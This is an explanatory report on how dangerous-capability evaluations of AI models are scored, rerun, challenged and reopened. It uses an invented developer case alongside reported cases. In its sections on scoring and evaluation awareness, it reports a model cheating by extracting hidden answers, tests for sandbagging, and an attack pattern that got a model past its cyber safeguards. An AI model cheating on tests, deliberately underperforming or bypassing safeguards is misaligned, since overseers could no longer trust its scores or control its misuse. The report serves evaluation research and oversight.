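# Challenging and rerunning dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

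## What does an evaluation result claim, and what does it mean to challenge it?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or taking over a company's computer network. Testers can rarely observe the harm itself. It would be too dangerous, for example, to give an amateur a chatbot and a laboratory to see whether they can make a bioweapon. Evaluators instead use what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls proxy tasks, such as a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen or a trial that measures how much a model helps people with a difficult task. They then compare performance with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator calls for stronger safeguards or other action. Safeguards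 are measures, such as refusal training and filters, that limit what users can obtain from a capable model.

Developers run these tests in-house and use the results to decide whether to release a model, and with which safeguards. Governments use the results to prepare for future developments; the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body, tests models both before and after release. The public mostly sees the results in the "system card" that a company publishes with a new model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that such assessments determine whether systems costing billions of dollars can go into use. Reliance on outside testers is also growing. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), six large companies signed a voluntary document in late September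 2026 that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Still, a result does not certify that a model is safe. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, described the science as too young for that.

### An invented case, from threat scenario to release

Suppose a developer called Norvik wants to release a model called N4. Norvik and N4 are fictional, but the test below resembles ones that AISI runs.

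Norvik's staff begin with a threat scenario, a description of how harm could happen. In this one, a criminal group of modest skill buys a stolen password for a hospital's network and uses N4 to take over the rest. Norvik bases its threshold on this scenario: N4 is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards if it can, with no human help, go from one stolen account to full control of a small, weakly defended network. For the tasks, the staff build a simulated network with 30 steps between the stolen account and the main server. They also set a decision rule in advance. Two complete takeovers in ten runs will put N4 above the threshold.

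The testers next choose a checkpoint, one saved version of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Later versions with the same name may behave differently. Norvik chooses the 3 March checkpoint. The testers then work on elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. They try out prompts on practice tasks that are not in the real test, because tuning on the test tasks can inflate the score. AISI also keeps practice and test tasks separate. The testers allow each run 50 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. They connect the model to a harness, the software that gives it tools, manages its memory and records its actions.

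After each of the ten runs, a script checks whether a marker file on the main server has changed. The file never changes, though N4 completes 19 of the 30 steps on average. Norvik concludes that N4 is below the threshold, and an executive who took no part in the testing approves a release on 20 April without a special filter for cyberattacks. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's account of practice among the large developers, describes the same kind of separation between testers and decision-makers.

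Norvik has measured only that the 3 March checkpoint, with these prompts, this harness and 50 million tokens a run, changed the marker file in none of ten attempts. Any broader claim is an inference. As Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position*, a score on any AI test is evidence of capability only under some theory of what being capable at the task means. Careful testers include the conditions in the claim. For example, when AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a model's success rate on cyber tasks of a certain length, the full claim includes the token budget, the required reliability, the time a human expert would need, and a proviso that the tasks must resemble those in AISI's set.

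### Where a challenge can land

A critic can challenge each link between the scenario and the release separately, and a fault in one link does not necessarily affect the others.

Even if every run is sound and every score is correct, a security expert may still object that Norvik set the threshold in the wrong place. Criminals who get 19 steps from the model might manage the other 11 themselves, or hire someone who can. More runs of the same test would not settle that objection, because it is about what level of ability is dangerous.

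A result also depends on which checkpoint was tested. If Norvik continued training N4 through March and April, the model that customers received on 20 April is not the one that was tested. In a real case, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts and could not complete a second simulation called "Cooling Tower". AISI later reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The later results don't make the earlier report wrong, because that report described a different checkpoint.

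The tasks can understate or overstate a model's capabilities. AISI pointed out that the earlier Mythos checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of "Cooling Tower", so its failure revealed little about how it would perform against the simulated industrial equipment. But AISI's simulated networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes success there easier than it would be against a well-defended company. Elicitation and the harness are open to challenge too, since a larger budget or better software might have improved the model's results.

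The way an evaluation is scored can greatly change its result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and estimated its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded the cheating attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. It still judged that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Discrediting a score therefore does not necessarily undermine the conclusion. Here, a critic would do better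 to challenge the other benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI itself.

The release decision is the last step. Someone may accept that N4 is below the threshold and still think the release is unwise, or accept that N4 is above it and think the safeguards are good enough.

### Re-scoring, rerun, re-evaluation, reopening and appeal

People who dispute a result often ask for it to be "looked at again", which can mean at least five different things.

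| Term | Meaning | In the Norvik case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Re-scoring | Grading the stored outputs of an earlier test again, without running the model | A reviewer reads the ten stored logs and finds two runs in which N4 seized the main server but left the marker file alone. The score moves from 0 to 2 out of 10. |
| Rerun | Running the same test again on the same checkpoint under the same conditions | Norvik makes ten more runs with the 3 March checkpoint and the same prompts, harness and budget. |
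| Re-evaluation | A new test with a changed model, method, task set or threat assumption | Norvik tests the checkpoint it released on 20 April, or allows 100 million tokens a run, or assumes a more skilled attacker. |
| Reopening | Withdrawing the settled status of a conclusion so that someone can confirm, change or annul it | Norvik announces that "below the threshold" no longer stands while it investigates. |
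| Appeal | A request that a person or body other than the original decision-maker review a decision | A hospital association asks someone other than the executive who approved the release to review it. |

Re-scoring, reruns and re-evaluations produce evidence. Reopening a conclusion changes its standing, and an appeal changes who judges it. Each can happen without the others. If the reviewer had found one hidden takeover instead of two, Norvik could have corrected the score and kept its conclusion, since the rule required two. If Norvik learned that it had tested the wrong checkpoint, it could reopen the conclusion before making any new runs. Whoever hears an appeal might decide it on the documents alone.

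Asking for the wrong remedy wastes time. Rerunning the March checkpoint cannot resolve a complaint about the April one. If a re-evaluation with twice the budget yields four takeovers in ten, it shows that the first result held only for the smaller budget, not that Norvik miscounted.

Re-scoring takes the fewest resources of the remedies because it doesn't require running the model again, provided that the logs survive. Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, can grade a stored log with the original scorer or a different one. According to AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, it adds the new scores beside the old ones by default, but a user can choose to overwrite them. The default is better in a dispute because it keeps both sets of scores available for inspection.

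Against all five stands finality, the rule or practice that a result stands unless someone meets stated grounds for reopening it.

### Testing what a model can do and testing what holds it back

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between claims about capability, claims about safeguards, and comparisons between models. The first two are easy to confuse because tests of either can produce the same score. Suppose Norvik had tested N4 with its public refusal training in place. The model might have declined the opening instruction every time and again scored 0 out of 10. That would be some evidence that N4 refuses crude requests, but no evidence about whether it can take over a network once somebody has talked it out of refusing.

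To test capability, evaluators want a version of the model that does not refuse. AISI asks for a "helpful only" version alongside the one the public will get, and for the ability to switch other safeguards on and off. A safeguard test needs the protections on and a determined attacker trying to get past them. OpenAI describes one such test, in which AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden cyber content across all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A finding like that refutes a claim about safeguards but does not change the capability score, and proof that a model is highly capable does not show that its safeguards fail.

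*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for testing both a model's capabilities and its safeguards, since a model may seem safe only because it is weak, while its safeguards remain untested. The distinction matters more than it used to. According to the forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI used to say that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities, but later said that their strongest models might have them and that safeguards prevent misuse. Once a company takes that position, a challenge to the release has to address the safeguards, because further argument about the capability score will change little.

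### "We found no evidence" and "the model cannot"

Success in a capability test is stronger evidence than failure. If N4 takes over the simulated network by legitimate means, it has shown that it can, whatever happens in later runs. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the cause may be a poor prompt, a small budget, a broken server or bad luck (a model that succeeds one time in five will still fail ten times in a row in about 11% of cases). "N4 cannot take over a network" is therefore a much stronger claim than "We found no evidence that N4 can take over a network", because it covers not only what was tried but every prompt, tool and budget that anyone might try, including ones that do not exist yet.

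Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper one. Their example is an old model, GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in a security benchmark. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. Casper and colleagues (2026) similarly write that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

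Negative results still have some value. Barnett and Thiergart concede that, for misuse by humans, a negative result could in principle hold up if the testers are better than the attackers at drawing out what the model can do, though they doubt that testers today meet that standard. It is still the right standard for Norvik, whose threshold concerns criminals of modest skill. Norvik needs to show that its testers tried harder, and with better tools, than such a group would, but it does not need to find the limit of N4's ability. To allow for the remaining uncertainty, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends a safety margin, which means treating the score as a lower bound and acting before it reaches the threshold.

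### Two kinds of error, and who contests them

A false clearance is a conclusion that a model is below a threshold when it is above it. If Norvik made that mistake, the consequences would fall on the hospital and its patients, who had no say in the test. A false alarm is a conclusion that a model is above a threshold when it is below it. Most of the burden then falls on the developer, through delay, extra filters and lost sales, but some falls on users with honest purposes, such as the hospital's own security staff.

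So outside researchers and the public usually have reason to contest clearances, while developers usually have reason to contest alarms. The LessWrong post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* contests clearances. It argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish test results that often look strong, but that the companies usually don't explain why those results indicate safety. Evaluations can also overestimate capabilities. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, and that the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers removed successes that came from exploiting shortcuts.

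Casper and colleagues hold that most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case, because testers see only the worst behaviour they manage to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether chemical and biological tests under- or overestimate risk. These positions are compatible, because a test can underestimate what a model can do and still overestimate the danger if the real task has obstacles that the test left out.

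The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may choose to send too many models for further assessment, since missing a harmful capability is worse than doing additional testing. This is a good argument for running another test but a weaker one for holding back a finished model, because a false alarm then does far more harm than wasting a few weeks of testers' time.

Developers are also better equipped than outsiders to check a result they doubt. A developer that suspects a false alarm has the checkpoints, logs and staff to investigate. Outsiders who suspect a false clearance often have limited access to the model, little information and little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes these limits and argues that wider access would reduce the number of missed capabilities. NPR reports that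 SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the company's Astra model before release, but got four. A voluntary standard adopted by several evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

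## Why can a repeated evaluation give a different result?

Suppose Norvik reruns its test of N4 with the same checkpoint and settings and gets one complete takeover in ten runs instead of none. The simplest explanation is chance. A rerun that deliberately changes nothing can only reveal causes that vary on their own. If Norvik's script misses takeovers that don't touch the marker file, it will miss them again. So although two matching results show that a test is repeatable, both can be wrong for the same reason.

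### Random sampling and unstable computation

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. An unusual draw might change a phrase in a short conversation, but in an agentic test, where the model works through many steps with tools, it can change an early choice, such as which server to inspect, and that choice can determine the rest of the run.

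*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured run-to-run variation using 60,000 recorded attempts by six systems (three models, each in two harnesses). The same system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and scores still varied at temperature zero.

A model can respond differently to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which removes the random draw from token selection. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government testing bodies from ten jurisdictions, points to "batching" as one cause in its *Best Practice*. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of rounded numbers, so the totals differ in their last digits. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this tiny difference can change which one the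 model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may diverge.

Plain reruns reveal this kind of variation, but a single rerun gives a poor idea of its size. It also helps to look at each task separately, because a stable total score can hide unstable results on the task that matters for a threshold. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding model five times in an identical set-up. Of 32 test points, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and got mixed results on the other 16, yet its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. In *ContractBench* (2026), eight of the 33 tasks accounted for most of the variation between runs.

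### How large a difference chance can produce

If every run has the same probability p of success and the runs are independent, the success rate over n runs has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured success rate and the true rate, p. When p is 0.5, the standard error is about 16 percentage points for ten runs and 5 points for a hundred. Halving it takes four times as many runs. Testers don't know p, so they use the measured rate instead, which works badly when that rate is near 0% or 100%. For Norvik's 0 out of 10, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain, but a true success rate as high as 26% would produce ten failures in a row about 5% of the time.

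*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports two evaluations of the same checkpoint on each of several benchmarks. Most pairs of scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points, but on a benchmark with only 50 tasks the gap was about 11 points. With 50 tasks, the standard error can be as large as 7 points for one score and 10 points for the difference between two scores, so an 11-point gap is not unusual.

AISI uses "The Last Ones", a 32-step network attack, as a dangerous-capability evaluation. The first Claude Mythos Preview checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 runs, and the newer one in 6 of 10. These success rates have standard errors of about 14 and 15 points, and the 30-point difference between them has a standard error of about 21, so the difference could be due to chance.

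Fisher's exact test suits small counts like these better. If the checkpoint made no difference, the nine completions in the twenty runs would be divided between the two groups by chance. The test calculates how often that division would be at least as uneven as 3 and 6. The only more even divisions are 4 and 5, or 5 and 4, which together come up about 63% of the time, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.37. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05 before they call a difference statistically significant. The newer checkpoint would have needed nine completions to reach that against 3 out of 10.

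So these counts alone do not establish whether the newer checkpoint is better at the attack or the two are equal, because ten runs of each are enough to detect only a very large improvement. AISI also had other evidence of improvement, including that the newer checkpoint completed a second simulation that the earlier one had failed to complete. The first three completions had already shown that Mythos Preview can complete the attack, so the comparison hardly matters to someone who only wants to know that.

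### Why ten runs of one task are not ten tasks

Even a thousand runs of "The Last Ones" would be weak evidence of how a model would do on a differently built network. The standard error formula requires independent results, but runs of the same task share everything that makes that task easy or hard for the model.

Suppose a model runs each of ten tasks ten times, always succeeding at five tasks and always failing at the other five. If we put n = 100 into the formula, the 50% success rate has a standard error of 5 points. But the last nine runs of each task only repeated the result of the first. The test therefore provides only ten results as evidence about tasks of this kind in general, and the standard error is about 16 points.

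*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that testers report a statistic called the intraclass correlation, which captures how much of this problem is present. It is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks, as opposed to differences between runs of the same task. If there are k tasks, m runs of each and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the standard error is approximately

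$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{km}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

When ρ is 0, every run counts as separate evidence, but when ρ is 1, only the number of tasks matters because m cancels out. If ρ is 0.5, the hundred runs in the example give a standard error of about 12 points.

METR's time horizons show how much the choice of tasks can matter. They measure general capability using software tasks, but also inform judgements about whether AI could automate AI research. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the test suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and a model typically attempts each task eight times. To estimate the uncertainty, METR recalculates the result many times, each time randomly selecting families, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks. The resulting range often extends from half the estimate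 to double it, and METR considers the selection of tasks the most important source of uncertainty.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at just under 12 hours using all its tasks, but at 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available ones. Almost all the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can influence the estimate. AISI's time horizons for cyber tasks have a similar weakness, because only six of the tasks take a human expert eight hours or more.

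Matching scores from a rerun on the same tasks can make a result look more general than it is. Only a re-evaluation with new tasks can test whether the result holds beyond the original ones.

### A different checkpoint or a different server

Even a perfect rerun of an old checkpoint may be irrelevant to the people asking for it if they use a newer one. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that partners received the newer Mythos checkpoint. They would have learned little about the model they were using from more runs of the older version.

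When outsiders test a model through an online service, the provider may replace the checkpoint without changing the model's name. If a repeated test then gives a different score, they have no way of knowing whether chance or the new weights caused the difference.

Results can differ between servers because, as the International Network's guidance warns, providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Some let it process less text at a time, and some store its weights with fewer digits to save memory (quantisation). Bugs in the software that runs the model can also weaken it. Rerunning the test on the same faulty server will probably produce the same low score. The guidance recommends trying a few tasks first and comparing the results with published scores from the developer or other testers.

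### Elicitation and the computing budget

A weak prompt or a small budget will usually limit a model's performance just as much when the evaluation is repeated. OpenAI notes that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance in AISI's simulated networks by up to 59%. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in its first ten runs at the higher budget and was still improving when the tokens ran out, which reruns at 10 million tokens would not have shown.

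Testers sometimes restrict the token budget on purpose. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates cyber time horizons, because without a cap the best models succeed so often that the calculation becomes impossible. AISI acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the cap, and it also solved the sixth on every attempt when the cap was removed.

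More tokens do not always help. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes tests run jointly by several countries' institutes, in which doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes for two openly available models. One model tended to give up early, and the other kept going but did not use the extra tokens productively. Evaluators therefore have to measure the effect of the token limit for each model by checking whether its success rate has levelled off before the limit.

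Results can also vary by chance when testers train a model further to elicit its capabilities. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites earlier work in which researchers trained copies of one model 2,100 times, varying only the random seed, and got substantially different results. A tester who trains a model this way before an evaluation can't learn whether the training run was a lucky one by testing the finished model again. The tester would have to repeat the training as well.

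### The harness

The clearest recent example of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must learn to play without instructions. The benchmark measures general capability, not dangerous skills. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports two headline scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize obtained the lower score with its Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

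The headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, which control how much reasoning the model does before it acts. The harnesses' scores still differ by a large amount at the same setting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company changed how the harness handled memory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI has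 an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support its view that these settings matter a great deal.

The right harness depends on the purpose of the evaluation. ARC Prize uses the Standard version to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. A dangerous-capability evaluation is usually meant to find out what a capable attacker could get from the model, and an attacker would pick whichever harness worked best.

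Running either version again would probably give a similar score, without showing that the other version gives a different one. People may then compare the two scores as if they came from the same test. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated widely alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. The outlet admits that its own coverage had made the same comparison.

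### Automated graders

Many evaluations use another AI model to grade the answers, and that model's output varies too. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), researchers ran the same 95 tasks 23 times without changing the configuration, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of this variation came from the model under test, but the grader also wrote new criteria for each task in every run, so it could grade the same task by different standards from one run to the next.

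A rerun combines variation from the grader with variation from other sources. Scoring the same answers again isolates the grader's variation. When *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had a grader score the same stored attempts three times, the results for each of two models stayed within 2 percentage points. Grader variation can therefore be small, and a grader that uses fixed criteria is likely to be more consistent than one that generates its own.

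A grader that gives the same result every time can still be wrong. In the joint exercise, participants compared two AI graders' judgments of whether the tested models had behaved safely with people's judgments. The graders disagreed with the people about 23% and 28% of the time on average. For most languages, the graders were more lenient because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. Rerunning the evaluation or repeating the grading with the same model would not expose that leniency, so someone has to check a sample by hand.

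### Scoring rules and statistical models

Changing the scoring rule can change a result substantially without any new runs. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3, about 71 and over 270 hours) differed only in how METR treated cheating. The two lower estimates were also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 40 hours for the first and from 13 to 11,400 hours for the second, because excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longer tasks.

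More runs would have produced more cheating, and METR would still have had to decide how to count it. METR believes that the test's prompts and the wording of its instructions can also influence the amount of cheating.

The statistics that turn task results into a headline number can contain mistakes of their own. METR models the probability that an AI system completes a task as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

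where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the system's time horizon, and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted this curve. The fitting procedure had included a penalty on large values of β, which made the curves too flat and pushed up the horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. Claude, GPT and the rest had not become any less capable, and METR had not run them again.

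The curve can also give a model a shorter estimated time horizon when its results improve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The extra successes on easy tasks made the curve steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length. Anyone with the original results and METR's formula could find a problem like this, but a rerun would not uncover it.

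The result also depends on how many attempts the evaluation allows and how many must succeed. A model that completes a task in 30% of independent attempts has a 97% chance of completing it at least once in ten tries, but less than a 3% chance of completing it three times in a row. All three figures describe the same ability, and which one is relevant depends on whether an attacker could try again after failing.

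### When several institutes run the same test

Because so many choices can affect a score, separate teams can get different results for the same model. In a pilot by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B. On a set of school maths problems, Singapore's institute measured an accuracy of 89.9%, the UK's 94.8% and the American one 96.4%. The scores differed even though all three teams showed the model eight worked examples before each question, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples.

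The teams then shared their code and logs to find the cause. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which put all three within 1.6 points of one another. If each team had only rerun its own version, the disagreement would probably have remained.

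On a second test, of reading comprehension, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The scores were 73.3 for the UK, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the United States, where the testers spent extra time improving the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step. Competent teams can get scores this different without making errors if they haven't agreed on how much effort to put in.

Both tests measure general capabilities. The later joint exercise came closer to testing dangerous ones. Teams from the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and InterCode. They began with a common set-up of ten attempts per task, and each team then varied different settings, so the exercise was better suited to showing which settings matter than how closely the teams agreed. One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other was largely unaffected.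 The models also ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved those tasks in other ways, but the faults may have lowered their scores, and a rerun in the same environment would have had the same faults.

The best figures on agreement between national institutes come from school maths tests, where every question has one correct answer. These figures give little reason to expect close agreement on a long cyberattack simulation unless the teams share their code and settings first.

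### A model that recognises it is being tested

A model may notice signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or an oddly convenient file. This is called evaluation awareness. It is a problem for a capability test if the model responds by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging, but a model can also recognise a test and still do its best.

OpenAI reports that the evaluation organisation Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging. Apollo created situations in which the model understood that a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. But in 52% of the samples, the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test, compared with none in the comparison versions. The high scores are good evidence that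 it did not hold back on those questions, because a model cannot score above its ability. They are weaker evidence about how it would behave if it believed the threat was real.

The main risk from sandbagging is a false clearance, whereas cheating can make a model look more capable than it is and cause a false alarm. Testers therefore have more reason to suspect sandbagging when a score is unexpectedly low than when it is high.

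Repeating the same test is a poor way to find out whether a model held back because it recognised the test. The scenario contains the same clues, so the model may hold back again and produce a consistent but misleading score. It is more useful to change the clues while keeping the task equally difficult, and see whether the score changes. Reading the model's reasoning can also help, and OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to it for this purpose. METR used such access with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. However, the International Network warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and there is no established way yet to measure how often that happens.

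### Tests on the live internet

Some tests cannot be repeated exactly, however careful the testers are. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) examines tests in which an AI system takes on a long, messy task, often using real websites and services. In the paper's own experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, when it forgot where it had stored some credentials.

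A second team could use the same instructions and model, but it could not recreate the conditions. Apple might change its forms or assign a different reviewer. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the information available to an agent on the internet grows over time. A later agent might find a published account of the first attempt and follow it. If the later agent succeeded where an earlier one had failed, it would be hard to tell whether it was more capable or had just looked up the answer.

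The result can also depend on human help. Testers step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are studying, and two teams may disagree about when that is justified. Cost limits how often anyone can run these experiments. The app experiment cost about $1,000, and an Anthropic experiment in which agents built a C compiler cost about $20,000. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that with so few runs, the variation between attempts can exceed the difference between two agents.

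Safety concerns can also prevent evaluators from repeating a test. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access, after incidents involving its own tests. A reviewer checking an earlier result from such an evaluation may have only the logs. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing logs so that others can look for mistakes, though the log of a single long task can contain hundreds of millions of tokens.

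## What evidence should reopen a result?

A different score on a second attempt seldom justifies reopening a conclusion, because chance alone can produce one. A challenger needs evidence of a fault in one of the steps from the threat scenario to the release decision. Company frameworks and EU law already contain some triggers for reopening a result. The classification below is this report's own synthesis and is not binding. For each kind of evidence, it gives the smallest response that could settle the question and an example from the invented Norvik case.

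| Evidence | Smallest adequate response | In the Norvik case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error in tasks or scoring | Re-scoring if only the grading was wrong; a re-evaluation if the task has to change | The script missed takeovers that left the marker file alone. |
| Leaked answers | A re-evaluation with the leak closed or with new tasks | N4 had seen a walkthrough of the simulated network. |
| Wrong checkpoint or incomplete disclosure | A corrected report, and a re-evaluation if nobody tested the released checkpoint | The report left out that the tested checkpoint was seven weeks older than the released one. |
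| Conflict of interest | A corrected report that discloses it, then a rerun by someone without the interest | The firm that built the simulated network owns shares in Norvik. |
| Stronger elicitation | A re-evaluation | With a better harness, N4 completes 27 steps on average instead of 19. |
| Contrary independent result | A comparison of the two set-ups, then a rerun if they match | A university gets three takeovers in ten runs from the same checkpoint. |
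| Incident in use | A study of the logs, then a re-evaluation modelled on the incident | Criminals use N4 to take over a clinic's network. |
| Changed threat | A new threshold for the stored results, or a re-evaluation if the old tasks don't fit the new threat | Gangs start hiring experts for the steps that N4 cannot do. |

A plain rerun makes sense only when the doubt is about who ran the test or whether luck decided the score.

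### Errors in the tasks and the answer key

The best-documented errors come from benchmarks of general capability in mathematics and programming. These are not dangerous-capability evaluations, but they can inform the same decisions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that accurate measurement matters for decisions under the company's Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its capability thresholds.

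FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. For each problem, a model submits a short program that returns its answer and gets either one point or none. If the reference answer is wrong, every model that solves the problem correctly gets no point for it.

Second reviews of a random sample of FrontierMath problems had at first found errors in only about 1 in 20. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported on the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after human review. It released the corrected set on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

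Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that correcting the errors raised every model's score but left the ranking similar, so the errors had been hiding ability in all the models. Errors like these would make a dangerous-capability evaluation more likely to clear a model wrongly.

Epoch in effect reopened its scores a month before it had corrected any of them, and it kept the old version of the benchmark available for comparison. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, says that Epoch then added scores on the new version for selected notable models. Other models have only their old scores, which should not be compared with new ones. If a correction affects only the reference answer, regrading the stored answers is enough, but if it changes the wording of the problem, the model has to try again because its old answer was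 to a different question.

OpenAI's audits of two programming benchmarks ended in withdrawal instead. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 tasks taken from open-source projects. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI had already cleaned this benchmark once, in 2024, when it had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept only those that seemed sound.

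OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the 500 tasks, those that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the hidden tests required details the description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description did not ask for.

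OpenAI audited tasks that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find errors that made o3 look less capable than it was. Tests that wrongly accept bad work would mostly be among the tasks o3 passed, which the audit left out. A developer that investigates only surprising failures, or only surprising successes, will correct its score in only one direction.

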